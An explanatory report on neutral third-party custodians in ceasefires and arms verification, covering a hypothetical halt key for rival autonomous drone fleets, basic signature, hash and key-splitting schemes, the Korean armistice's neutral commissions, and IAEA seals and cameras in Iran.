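# Neutral custodians and third-party-held keys in military verification and ceasefires

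## What an outsider can be trusted with, and what a halt key would be

A neutral custodian is an outsider who holds something sensitive, such as weapons, nuclear material, data or a code, for two rivals on terms both have agreed to. After the Korean armistice of 1953, a commission of neutral states sent teams to count the arms entering the peninsula, and in 2026 governments were still discussing whether another country might store Iran's enriched uranium. The spread of autonomous weapons raises the newer possibility of a halt key, which is a secret code or signing key whose use would make both rivals' autonomous weapons stop attacking. No public record shows two rival states handing such a key to anyone. The evidence on whether they could comes from precedents in other fields, unbuilt proposals and technical analysis.

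### States A and B

Suppose two states, A and B, share a disputed border and each keeps a few hundred armed drones close to it. Both have set their drones to return fire without waiting for an operator, since the other side would probably shoot down a drone that waited. One morning a sensor on one of A's drones misreads sun glint as the flame of a rocket launch, and A's drones fire. B's drones, now under real attack, fire back. Within a minute the exchange has spread along the border. The two leaders have a hotline, but they are still asking their own staffs what happened. A third party that both states trust to some degree holds a code. If it sends the code, both fleets stop attacking.

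The border and the morning are invented, but the mechanism comes from Altmann and Sauer's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). The paper describes swarms facing each other at close range, with software that has to evade or counter-attack within a split second or risk losing the swarm. It gives sun glint as an example of a false alarm and compares it to Cold War false alarms, when sunlight reflected off clouds and training tapes accidentally fed into the warning system both looked like a nuclear attack. Officers then had 10 to 30 minutes to check again before missiles would arrive, and several hours for bombers, whereas A and B have seconds.

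The exchange could also start without any error. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which leaders tighten the rules in their border drones to look tough during negotiations. A small violation then triggers a response that crosses a deeper boundary, and each response provokes another. The danger is greater if A and B also have nuclear weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) warned that military AI outside the nuclear forces may leave less time for decisions in a crisis, making miscalculation more likely.

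How far off is such a border? The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person switches it on, it attacks when its sensor readings match a general target profile, such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. Landmines fit this definition, as do the guns that ships use against incoming missiles. But according to the ICRC, human operators supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, and armies generally use them only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships.

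InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a Swedish test in January 2026 in which a small drone found several objects on a snowy range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. A pilot stood by but did not intervene. Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026) notes that the drone depended on a map people had drawn for it. Activists say drones that strike independently have appeared in war only in select instances, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). The UN talks ended in November 2026 with an agreement to work on a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules. Two large fleets operating without human involvement are therefore plausible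 in the near future, but no border has them today.

### Why rivals might want an outsider

Stock markets have already had to deal with programs that react to each other faster than people can follow. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by more than 9 percent in five minutes, and trading algorithms amplified the fall. Exchanges have circuit breakers, which are rules that suspend trading when prices move too fast. These work because they belong to the exchange, not the traders. *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, observes that combat has no equivalent of the exchange. Altmann and Sauer made the same point about international politics in general, where no overarching authority exists to enforce shared rules. A halt key is an attempt to create a very small part of such an authority.

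The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a breaker that involves no outsider. A treaty would require every military AI system to contain one, and it would trip when an "escalation metric", built from factors such as the number of combatants, the number of fronts and the variety of weapons in use, crossed a threshold. Surveillance would keep running so that commanders could see what was happening. The Center concedes that an aggressor might take what it wants while staying under the threshold. Another difficulty is that somebody has to measure the metric, and during a fight the only instruments on the spot belong to A and B.

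Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, encounter the same problem when they consider weapons with built-in limits as a way for the United States to reassure its adversaries. A geofence, which disables a weapon outside a permitted area, only has to establish where the weapon is, but a rule against striking first has to establish who attacked whom. Each side also has reasons to want a rule it can cheat. In the A and B case, the rule would have failed without any cheating. A's drones registered an attack and B's drones suffered one, so "fire only if attacked" would have let both fleets fire.

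The remaining option is for A to promise to call off its drones if B does the same, but the side that stops first loses drones for as long as the other keeps shooting. James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) gave the standard account of this kind of problem, in which two states may both prefer a bargain to a war and still fight because neither can credibly commit to keeping the bargain. Patell and Guest define a commitment as credible when adversaries believe that its maker will uphold it, and B has little basis for believing A. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2018) noted in a working paper that turning a supervised weapon into a fully autonomous one could be as simple as throwing a software switch. Altmann and Sauer add that even if A opened its software to inspection, A could change it back within minutes of the inspectors leaving. Where an advanced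 AI model makes the decisions, reading the software would not be enough, since *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds no existing method for verifying that a model will not escalate catastrophically.

Neither side will give its code to the other, either. If B held a code that stopped A's fleet, B could send it just before invading.

There is some evidence that outsiders can break this kind of deadlock. Barbara Walter, in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), compared wars between 1940 and 1990 and found that 55 percent of wars between states ended at the bargaining table, against 20 percent of civil wars. Civil war negotiations always succeeded when a third party agreed to enforce the terms, and usually failed when none did. This applies only partly to A and B, because Walter's guarantors undertook to enforce a peace, which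 a clerk with a code cannot do. Outsiders may also prefer to guarantee settlements that already look likely to hold, which would make their guarantees seem more effective than they are.

Researchers working on AI chips have also wanted a third party. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the ideal as a trusted outsider who inspects both sides, passes on only high-level findings about compliance, and could even enforce the rules. It then proposes replacing that outsider with a tamper-resistant mechanism on the chip itself. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, extend the idea to weapons, suggesting that states might prove to each other that their drones require a human in the loop. They call binding enforcement inside weapons "still quite speculative". Among the questions they leave open is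 how to prevent a state from swapping the restricted chip for an ordinary one when war comes, which would also be a problem for a halt key.

*Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* suggests a more modest remedy, an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which rivals would share information about the AI-enabled systems they deploy. It needs no custodian and requires much less of both sides. It might make the false alarm rarer or help the leaders understand it afterwards, but it provides no way to stop the drones in the first minute.

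### Four levels of access

What rivals give up to an outsider varies a great deal, and the differences matter more than the word "neutral" does.

| Level | What the custodian can do | Example | What a bad custodian could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | Count, observe and report | Neutral officers record arms arriving in Korea after 1953 | Misreport, or pass secrets to the other side |
| Sealing | Attach a device that shows whether anyone has opened or altered something | A nuclear inspector puts a numbered seal on a container of uranium | Overlook a broken seal |
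| Holding | Keep an item and release it only on agreed conditions | A foreign state stores another country's enriched uranium | Keep it, lose it or hand it to the rival |
| Acting | Start, stop or block the use of force | A UN official in 1990s Bosnia refuses consent to a NATO air strike | Disarm one side at the worst moment |

A state can still do as it likes while an outsider watches. If its material is under seal, it can cut the seal and take the material back, though others will find out. An outsider can also hold the item, which takes it out of the owner's hands. This arrangement is usually called escrow, and the holder may release or return an item or a secret only when stated conditions are met. Even then, Patell and Guest warn, a state with enough military power might seize its assets back. They class escrow between great powers among their speculative mechanisms, which lie far outside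 current policy.

A halt key lets its custodian act, even though the custodian physically holds only a number in a safe. The custodian can use it to change what A's whole fleet does, from a distance and without A's agreement at that moment. By comparison, a custodian who stores A's rifles cannot fire them or affect the rifles that A has kept. Most of the precedents involve watching, sealing or holding. The main exception is the UN's veto over air strikes, which was part of a dual key, an arrangement in which two parties must both consent before an action can go ahead. The veto blocked attacks that had not yet begun, and the aircraft belonged to NATO, not to the parties at war.

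### Signatures, hashes and split keys

Three pieces of cryptography recur in proposals for custodians, and each does a narrow job.

A digital signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. The sender signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used scheme, the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the message 4, the custodian computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. A drone that receives the message 4 with the signature 16 computes 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which matches the message. If an enemy changes the message to 5, the check fails. Anyone could work out the private key from numbers this small, so real keys are hundreds of digits long. This method suits a halt key because the drones carry only the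 public key. An enemy who captures and dismantles one learns how to check a stop message but still cannot forge one. The enemy could record a genuine message and replay it later, so each message also needs a date or a serial number.

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a record of any length. Changing one character of the record produces a completely different code, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same code. A hash can therefore serve as a commitment, a code that lets others detect later changes to a hidden record. On Monday A writes "Northern base: 120 drones", adds a long random string, and gives B only the hash. On Friday A reveals the record and the string, and B recalculates the hash. If A had changed 120 to 90, the codes would not match. Without the random string, B could work out the hidden number on Monday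 by hashing the record with every number from 0 to 10,000 until one matched. A commitment cannot show that the base actually had 120 drones.

A threshold scheme splits a key among several holders so that a set number of them must act together to use it. Suppose the key is 7, and a line starts at height 7 and rises by 3 at each step, reaching 10 after one step, 13 after two and 16 after three. Each of three holders gets one of these points. Any two of them can draw the line and follow it back to 7, but one alone cannot, because lines from every possible starting height could pass through a single point. Requiring three holders out of five takes a curve instead of a line, and real schemes use remainders, as in the signature example, so that a single share reveals nothing about the key. A and B would therefore not have to depend on any one custodian being trustworthy, or even reachable, as long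 as enough of the others were.

### Stop codes, renewable permissions and the limits of precedent

A halt key could be either a stop code or a renewable permission. Weapons with a stop code keep operating until they receive it, so jamming defeats it. Under a renewable permission, weapons stop when nobody renews their time-limited authorisation, so jamming can disable a fleet even when its owner has done nothing wrong. Aarne and Petrie discuss a related scheme for data centres, an operating licence that would let each bloc of states disable much of the others' AI computing power without involving an outsider.

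Either version differs from the historical cases in speed. Neutral inspectors in the twentieth century worked over days and months, and a late report was still useful. Human Rights Watch told UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2025 that the control a kill switch provides depends on how much time its operator has to intervene, and the custodian between A and B might have less than a minute to decide whether the alarm was false. The stakes are also higher. If an observer miscounts rifles, somebody can count them again, but a fleet that stops while the other side's keeps firing may be destroyed before anyone can correct the mistake. Many of the outsiders in the historical cases also dealt with guerrilla movements, exhausted armies or states under sanctions, which had strong reasons to accept supervision. A and B may be major powers without those reasons.

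The arms count in Korea and the seals on uranium can show how neutrals are chosen, how hosts obstruct them, and how a custodian behaves when one side cheats. But no state under fire has yet had to decide whether to leave its own drones open to a halt code held by a foreign party, so these cases are no guide to whether one would.

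## Korea's neutral commission and India's custody of prisoners

The armistice of 27 July 1953 stopped the fighting in Korea without settling what the war was about. It was between the UN Command, a US-led force in which 16 countries fought alongside South Korea, and the armies of North Korea and China. Each side had reason to fear that the other would use the pause to prepare a new attack. The two sides agreed that a commission of four neutral states would count the troops and weapons coming into Korea, and that a second commission, made up of the same four states and India, would take custody of prisoners of war who refused to go home. The first commission could only observe and report, and its inspections lasted less than three years. The second held the prisoners in fenced camps and finished its work within about seven months of the armistice.

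### Two neutrals for each side

The armistice, in "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement between the Commander-in-Chief, United Nations Command, on the one hand* (1953), limited reinforcement in two clauses. Under paragraph 13(c), a side could bring in soldiers only to replace others who had left, and no more than 35,000 a month. Under paragraph 13(d), it could replace combat aircraft, armoured vehicles, weapons and ammunition that had been lost or worn out, but only piece for piece, with items "of the same effectiveness and the same type". All replacements had to come through ten named ports of entry, five in the north and five in the south, some of which were railway stations or airfields.

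The armistice created the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to check compliance. The UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, while North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia, both communist allies of the Soviet Union. All four qualified because the armistice defined a neutral nation as one whose combat forces had not taken part in the war, so a state could count as neutral even if it wanted one side to win.

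Each of the four appointed one senior officer to the commission, which could act whenever equal numbers from the two pairs were present. The armistice provided no way to break a tie. The commission reported to the Military Armistice Commission, a body of five officers from each side that also had no chairman and was supposed to settle violations by negotiation. Even if all four neutrals had agreed that one side was cheating, they would have reported it to a body in which that side held half the seats.

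The arrangement protected both sides from being outvoted by unfriendly neutrals, which is probably why both could sign it. Jonsson (2006), in *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC*, quotes the American scholar Fred Iklé, who wrote that US negotiators saw the commission as essential to preventing a North Korean arms build-up, but who judged the outcome "worse than useless".

### What happened at the ports

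The two sides agreed on a procedure for checking shipments in September 1953, and United Nations Command's *Index to Agreements Subsequent to the Signing of the Armistice Agreement* (2017) records it. If the UN Command landed 20 tanks at Pusan, one of the southern ports, the port authorities would notify the inspection team in advance. The team, made up of at least four officers, half from each pair of neutrals, would go to the dock and count the tanks, but it had no right to examine secret designs. The UN Command would have to report the shipment within ten days and say what had become of the 20 old tanks. For troops the deadline was 72 hours. The team would send its own findings to the commission, which would evaluate them and pass the result to the Military Armistice Commission.

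Ten teams were stationed at the ports. Ten mobile teams waited near Panmunjom, in the demilitarised zone between the armies. If the UN Command suspected that tanks had entered the north somewhere other than the ports, its senior officer could ask the commission to send a mobile team to investigate.

The host was involved in nearly every step. It announced the shipments, kept the shipping papers and, under an agreement of October 1953, supplied and transported all the teams in its territory. The Swedes, with 75 people, and the Swiss, with 96, relied on this support. Poland and Czechoslovakia sent about 300 people each and brought their own supplies and communications, but they still depended on the host for information about upcoming shipments.

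According to Jonsson, inspectors in the north had to announce checks two hours ahead. They saw only the transports that the North Koreans had declared, and never the original documents. At Manpo, a railway crossing on the Chinese border, they checked about four trains a week, and what they found always matched the declaration exactly. These matches proved very little, because the North Koreans chose what the inspectors saw. Sven Grafström, who led the Swedish delegation, described an inspection in November 1953 at Sinuiju, another border town. A party of about 30, including interpreters and liaison officers, toured one railway station and found boxes of apples, then toured a second and found scrap metal.

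Grafström thought effective control would take at least a hundred inspection sites on each side instead of five. The armistice had specified the ports to be inspected, so smugglers only had to use a different route. According to Time's July 1957 report *KOREA*, the northern side built railway tracks around the ports and ran trainloads of new equipment along them.

The mobile teams should have covered that gap, and the case of Uiju airfield shows why they did not. On 12 October 1953 the UN Command asked for an inspection there after receiving intelligence that North Korea had smuggled in jet fighters in shipping containers. The Polish and Czechoslovak members asked how such a transport could have been possible, complained of a formal mistake in the request, and refused to send a team. When a team finally went, it inspected the airfield but not the surrounding area, and found no containers.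 There were fighters at the base, however, and the Swiss member asked for its flight records to find out whether they had been there since before the armistice. The commander refused. The Czechoslovak members then proposed reporting that the aircraft had been there during the war, but Sweden and Switzerland would not agree, and the commission sent no report.

The parties disagreed about when the aircraft had arrived, not whether they existed, and only North Korea had the records that could have settled the question. A commission with an odd number of members could have produced a majority report, but it would have had no better evidence.

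Czechoslovak sources, as well as Western witnesses, support the accusation of northern obstruction. Charles University's *Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission and Repatriation Commission*, a Czech history of the mission, finds that internal Czechoslovak reports complained of false information and insufficient help from North Korea. These complaints are striking because North Korea had nominated Czechoslovakia, which, by the same account, approached the early mission as ideological warfare on enemy territory.

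### Obstruction in the south

Inspections went better in the south at first, because the UN Command was moving large numbers of troops and let the teams watch. But Grafström thought its paperwork was so careless that the Swedes and Swiss had trouble evaluating the figures. From April 1954 the UN Command imposed restrictions much like those in the north. It stopped showing the teams original documents and made them apply before checking arriving troops.

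By 1956 the south may have been the harder place to work. Minister Real, the head of the Swiss delegation, called the restrictions there the crux of the commission's work in his 1956 report, *Schlussbericht des Chefs der schweizerischen NNSC-Delegation, Minister Real* (Real 2023). The UN Command had handed much of the running of the ports to South Koreans, and it wanted to keep inspectors away from them to avoid incidents. It offered inspections from the air by helicopter instead of checks on the ground. Real accepted these as an exception, but he thought the overall situation was hardly compatible with the armistice any more. He noted that the Poles and Czechoslovaks almost never complained about it, and guessed that they wanted to preserve the commission no matter what.

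South Korea had not signed the armistice, and its president, Syngman Rhee, did not regard the commission as neutral. Around New Year 1955 his chief of police advised the Polish and Czechoslovak members to leave, saying nobody could guarantee their safety. In August the government ordered all the commission's teams to leave by midnight on the 13th. Demonstrators blocked the causeway to the island where the Inchon team lived. *Disturbances in Korea* (The Press, 1955) quotes a UN Command spokesman as saying that supplies were reaching the team by boat. US soldiers used tear gas to hold back a crowd that tried to storm the compound.

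All four neutrals rejected the ultimatum, as Papers Past's *South Korean Ultimatum* records. The US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, sympathized with South Korea's complaint about the communist inspectors but told reporters that the UN Command had a duty to protect the inspectors, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on his news conference of 10 August. American troops were therefore guarding Polish and Czechoslovak officers, whom Washington suspected of spying, against a South Korean crowd.

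### How inspection ended

The neutrals were already trying to reduce their own role. In April 1955 Sweden proposed withdrawing every team from the ports. Poland and Czechoslovakia offered instead to halve the size of the teams. On 3 May all four agreed to withdraw from two ports on each side and to staff the remaining six with pairs of officers, one from each camp. The two armies accepted this on 29 August, and the commission reported on 8 September that it had made the cuts.

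Washington accepted the reduction as a step towards ending inspection altogether. In *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs*, Sebald gave Dulles three options in August 1955. The UN Command could end inspections in the south at once, accept the cut and then press Sweden and Switzerland to take a final step by 15 October, or give the northern side two months to file complete reports and stop obstructing. Sebald considered the third option safe to offer because compliance would require the other side to admit to continual violations, an "impossible cost". Dulles chose to accept the cut first. The Swedes and Swiss had still not left by the end of October. They too thought the commission was useless, but they did not want to leave on American terms and damage their relations with China and the Soviet Union.

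On 31 May 1956 the UN Command suspended the parts of the armistice that governed inspections in the south. Its representative, General Robert Gard, said the northern side had filed 162 reports on combat equipment, none of which mentioned aircraft, while the UN Command had filed 1,969 over the same period. He also said the Poles and Czechoslovaks had blocked inspections in the north. In a later report to the UN, quoted in another U.S. State Department *Editorial Note*, Washington called the suspension a "remedial step" by one party to a contract that the other had broken. The British government told Parliament much the same and said the suspension would last only while the other side remained in default (Hansard, 1956).

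The northern side denied importing weapons in breach of 13(d), accused the UN Command of violations and demanded that it withdraw the statement. China had argued in April that the commission's difficulties would disappear only when foreign forces left and Korea was reunited. Still, North Korea was willing to accept the port teams' temporary withdrawal as long as the commission survived.

On 5 June, at Swiss urging, the commission tried to turn the order into an agreement. It offered to withdraw the teams provisionally if it could keep the right to send them out again, but the two armies could not agree on this. In a short letter on the evening of 8 June, Gard gave the commission only hours to stop work in the south. The commission met after midnight and recalled every team, including those in the north. Real protested that the UN Command had failed to show even minimal international courtesy.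 The Swiss delegation then shrank from 96 people to 14.

Jonsson concludes that the UN Command's suspension violated the armistice, which allowed changes only by mutual agreement. The contract argument has some force because the teams saw so little in the north, but Gard also claimed that his own side had cooperated fully, which Real's account contradicts. Real noted that most of the charges against the Poles and Czechoslovaks dated from before the autumn of 1955. He thought the commission had neither the authority nor enough evidence to rule on whether the suspension was legal.

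The suspension left 13(d) in force, so for a year both sides remained bound by the limit on weapons while nobody inspected the ports.

### Dropping the limit on weapons

American officials were divided over whether to abandon 13(d) too. Parsons argued against it in November 1956 in *Memorandum From the Director of the Office of Northeast Asian Affairs (Parsons)*, calling the paragraph the most important part of the armistice after the cease-fire. The army complained that its equipment was becoming obsolete, but he thought a liberal reading of 13(d) could solve that. He argued that suspension would make sense only if the communist side were staging a sharp build-up, "which is not now the case". He added that the UN Command had kept poor records of its worn-out equipment and did not want to report the new types it planned to bring in.

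The military view prevailed seven months later. On 21 June 1957, General Homer Litzenberg told the other side at Panmunjom that the UN Command no longer considered itself bound by 13(d). He said the limit would return once the military balance had been restored and the northern side had shown it was willing to comply. General Jung Kook Rok replied that Washington wanted to turn South Korea into an "American base of atomic warfare", as quoted in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting.

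Time reported the American claim that North Korea had no jets and no working airfields for them when the war ended, but had more than 500 jet fighters and 25 airfields by the spring of 1957. If those figures are even roughly right, the North had broken 13(d) on a large scale. Parsons's memo suggests that much of this force was already there in 1956, when the State Department saw no emergency. The General's reply also had some basis in fact. F-100 fighters able to carry atomic bombs were about to move to South Korea, and in January 1958 the United States deployed nuclear-armed Honest John missiles and atomic cannon there.

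The commission could not agree on a response. Poland and Czechoslovakia wanted it to condemn the American decision as a threat to peace, while Sweden and Switzerland answered that the matter lay outside its mandate. The UN Command stopped reporting its equipment to the commission, which from July 1957 evaluated only figures on troop movements.

It is hard to say how much better a well-designed commission would have done. With more sites, surprise visits and a fifth member, it would have seen more and been harder to dismiss as half communist. But the neutrals could only report to the two armies that were breaking the rules. The northern side wanted jets, the UN Command wanted modern weapons, and each could end inspection on its own territory whenever it chose.

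### A commission without inspections

The commission became more popular once it no longer got in the way of rearmament. In July 1957, less than two years after the siege at Inchon, South Korea's chief of staff thanked the Swedish delegate for his country's work. Officers from the northern side told a Swedish general that the commission was the only obstacle to a new war. Zala, Steiner and Bär (2023) note in *Die Schweiz und die NNSC*, a collection of Swiss diplomatic documents, that the commission's mere presence has been seen as a guarantee of the armistice since 1956. Jonsson agrees that it helped keep the peace. The evidence is largely compliments from the parties and the delegates' own reports, and the American troops in South Korea were surely a larger deterrent.

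Letting each side choose its own neutrals caused a different problem when the Cold War ended. Poland and Czechoslovakia stopped being communist, and North Korea no longer wanted them. When Czechoslovakia split in 1993, North Korea refused to recognise the Czech Republic as its successor and made the delegation leave that April. It told Poland in November 1994 that its appointment had expired, and forced the Poles out of their camp in early 1995. The armistice had no procedure for replacing a neutral whose politics had changed, so North Korea was left with no neutrals on its side, and it has not recognised the commission since 1995.

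Poland still holds its seat, and its delegates now travel through South Korea to attend occasional meetings. Switzerland and Sweden each keep about five officers beside the demilitarised zone. They observe the large US and South Korean exercises, monitor troop levels in the south and sometimes join the UN Command's investigations of incidents. They may also interview North Koreans who cross into the south to find out whether they want to return. For years the delegations announced each new report by opening the door on the North Korean side of their hut, but nobody came to collect it. They stopped in 2014 after North Korea indicated that it found the gesture offensive.

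Sweden joined NATO in March 2024, which leaves Switzerland as the only founding member of the commission outside the alliance. Sweden's formal status has not changed, because the armistice defines neutral nations only as those whose combat forces did not fight in the Korean War. The practical effect is small, since North Korea had ignored the Swedes for almost 30 years by then. But negotiators of a new agreement would now find far fewer states that both rivals would regard as neutral.

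### India and the prisoners who would not go home

A dispute over prisoners had held up the armistice talks for more than a year. The UN Command held thousands of Chinese and North Koreans who did not want to return, and it refused to send them back by force. China and North Korea suspected the Command of pressuring them to refuse. The two sides agreed to place these prisoners in neutral custody while the prisoners decided whether to return.

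An annex to the armistice set the terms of custody. Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia each had a seat on the Neutral Nations Repatriation Commission, but India chaired it, acted as umpire and supplied all the troops. The commission decided by majority vote, so India's vote settled the matter if the other four split evenly. The captors' soldiers had to withdraw from the camps and leave the Indians in sole control. The supervisory commission had no comparable power to take custody, because its role was to monitor.

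The annex also gave representatives of the prisoners' home countries 90 days to visit the camps and explain the prisoners' right to return, with the neutrals and the captors listening. A political conference of the two sides would then have 30 days to decide what to do with anyone who still refused to go home. If the conference reached no agreement, the commission was to declare the remaining prisoners civilians on day 120, help those who wanted to settle in neutral countries, and dissolve itself 30 days later.

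Rhee interfered before India could take custody of the prisoners. The two sides signed these terms on 8 June 1953, and ten days later South Korean guards let more than 25,000 North Korean prisoners leave their camps. Rhee also refused to let Indian soldiers set foot in South Korea, so American helicopters flew them from the coast to the new camps in the demilitarised zone. India sent between 5,000 and 6,000 troops. In September they took over about 22,600 prisoners from the UN Command, roughly 14,700 of them Chinese, and 359 from the northern side, including 23 Americans and one Briton.

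The Indians took charge of the camps, but well-organised groups ran many of the compounds, and prisoners often refused to come out and hear the explanations. The terms forbade the use of force to make anyone go home or stay, and the Indian chairman, General K. S. Thimayya, would not force prisoners to attend the explanations. Most never did. Just over 600 of the prisoners from the southern camps chose to go home.

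The political conference never met. The annex covered what to do if the conference failed to agree, but not if it never took place, and the parties read it differently. The UN Command insisted that the prisoners became civilians on day 120 regardless. China and North Korea wanted India to keep them and continue the explanations. Thimayya concluded that he could neither free them nor hold them any longer. On 20 January 1954, just before the deadline, his troops began returning them to their captors. He asked that they not be released until the two sides had agreed on their future. The UN Command took back about 21,800 and released them as civilians within days. Most of the Chinese went to Taiwan. Fewer than 90 prisoners sailed to India with the troops who had guarded them.

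India had done most of what the terms required, in a dispute that had stalled the armistice talks for over a year. Its task was easier than counting weapons because the job was temporary, the prisoners were in a few guarded camps, one country was clearly in charge, and neither army needed the men back to defend itself. But the result depended heavily on what India did when its instructions didn't cover a situation. It returned the remaining prisoners to the sides that had captured them, which looked neutral but gave the UN Command the outcome it had wanted from the beginning.

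## Nuclear seals, cameras and offers to hold Iran's uranium abroad

The neutral teams in Korea could report only what they saw while at the port. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem, because nobody can afford to keep a person beside every container of uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body in Vienna that checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons, uses seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. They are meant to preserve "continuity of knowledge", the agency's term for unbroken evidence that material an inspector once measured is still in place. If there is a gap in that evidence, inspectors have to return and measure the material again, which requires the host's cooperation.

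Monitoring of Iran's nuclear sites has broken down in stages since 2021, partly because of Iran's decisions and partly because Israel and the United States bombed the sites. Other governments have proposed several times that Iran send its enriched uranium abroad, which it did on a large scale once, in 2015.

### How the seals work

After measuring a container of enriched uranium, an inspector can seal it so that she can tell later whether anyone has opened it. She loops a stranded wire around the closure, threads it through a coin-sized metal base, and snaps a copper cap onto the base. The inside of the cap has random scratches and smears of solder, which the Agency has photographed. When she returns, she checks the wire and the container for damage, cuts the wire and takes the seal to Vienna. Staff there compare the inside of the cap with the photograph, because a forged cap would have different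 scratches. The Agency has used this type of seal since the 1960s, and it verified over 17,000 passive seals in 2021, according to Wagman's article *Small device, big effect* in the Agency's bulletin.

A cheat who cannot copy the seal might try to go around it, for example by opening the back of the container and welding it shut again. In its 2011 manual, *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*, the IAEA therefore treats the container, the wire and the seal as one system and requires inspectors to examine all three. For some containers, the agency can scan the surface with a laser and compare the pattern of pits, dents and corrosion with an earlier scan.

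Nobody can confirm the metal cap's identity until it reaches headquarters. The Agency has been replacing it with an aluminium and polycarbonate seal that inspectors can check on the spot. The inspector takes three reference photographs when she attaches the new seal, and software helps her compare them with new ones on her next visit. Wagman describes plans to expand the new seal's use from 2023 until it has entirely replaced the metal caps.

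Inspectors can also check fibre-optic seals, known as COBRA seals, in the field. These use a bundle of plastic fibres instead of a wire, and closing the seal arranges the ends of the fibres in a random pattern. The inspector shines a light into the loop and photographs the resulting pattern. About 1,000 COBRA seals are in place, according to the IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards*.

An electronic seal also keeps a log. The model in the 2011 manual sends a pulse of laser light around an optical fibre about eight times a second and records the date, time and length of every opening. Anyone trying to defeat it by splicing the fibre would have to finish between two pulses, and the IAEA knew of no way to do that. If someone opens the seal's housing, the electronics erase the secret keys that authenticate its messages, so the seal can no longer produce records that look genuine. The host's staff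 may attach one of these seals, provided an IAEA inspector checks it before anyone removes it.

Seals and cameras don't stop anybody from taking the uranium, and the IAEA states in the manual that its seals were never designed to give physical protection. An electronic seal can alert the Agency in Vienna within minutes of being opened, but the Agency has no guards to send. It can report to its Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, which can refer the matter to the UN Security Council. In December 2002 North Korea removed the Agency's seals at its Yongbyon nuclear complex, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. The seals served their purpose, because the breach was known at once, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon less than four years later.

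It is disputed whether the seals can be relied on even to reveal tampering. In 1997 Roger Johnston and Anthony Garcia, of the US weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, reported that their team had found a quick and cheap way to defeat each of the 94 kinds of commercial and government seal it tested. The tests don't show how well a trained inspector would do against a particular cheat, and Johnston has long argued that better training and procedures would catch many attacks. But a critique published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, gives a reason to worry about the Agency's seals in particular. According to the critique, the metal cap comes from a seal for domestic use in the United States, which the Agency adopted with very minor changes. A domestic seal has to expose a thief or a dishonest employee who may have a few minutes alone with it, whereas the Agency's adversary may be a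 government with laboratories, spare seals to practise on and a year of undisturbed access to the building.

An independent body assesses every type of seal for weaknesses before the Agency authorises it. Where material is hard to reach, the Agency often monitors it with two devices that a cheat would have to defeat in different ways, such as a seal and a camera.

### Cameras, and who controls the recordings

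The Agency sets each camera to photograph any removal at least twice, so that the images also show which way the object went. If a crane needed ten minutes to lift a cask of spent fuel out of a pond, a picture every four minutes would be enough. A sealed housing protects the camera's electronics, and the camera authenticates each image before storing it, so that the Agency can detect an altered or substituted picture. The generation of cameras that the Agency began introducing in 2012 authenticates images with public-key signatures, which also make it easier for a host and a monitor to share one camera. According to an older IAEA article, the Agency had more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals around the world.

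Some cameras send their images straight to Vienna. Others store them on a memory card until an inspector collects it, and one portable model can run on batteries for up to 100 days. In both cases, the Agency depends on the host, which controls the building and usually supplies the electricity and the lighting needed for useful images. Even if the images are signed, the host can refuse to let the recordings leave, as Iran did in 2021.

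### Iran keeps the recordings

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The deal gave the Agency far more access than an ordinary safeguards agreement, including cameras in the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. In May 2018 the United States withdrew and restored its sanctions. President Trump objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal did not restrict Iran's missiles. Iran responded that the Agency had repeatedly found it in compliance, and a year later it began to exceed the limits.

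In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's most prominent nuclear scientist. Iran's parliament responded with a law ordering the government to end the extra monitoring unless Iran got sanctions relief within about two months. On 21 February 2021, two days before the deadline, the Agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, reached a compromise in Tehran. The cameras would keep recording for up to three months, but Iran would hold the recordings. It would give them to the Agency if sanctions ended and erase them otherwise.

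This was a form of escrow in which the inspected state itself held the recordings. It suited both sides for a while. Iranian officials could tell parliament that the Agency was seeing nothing, while Grossi preserved the chance to reconstruct the missing months later. The obvious weakness was that only Iran's interest in a future deal kept the recordings safe.

The two sides extended the arrangement to 24 June 2021 and then let it lapse. On 12 September they agreed that inspectors could service the cameras and replace full memory cards. The used cards would stay in Iran under the joint seals of the Agency and Iran's atomic energy organisation, so Iran could no longer get to them without leaving evidence.

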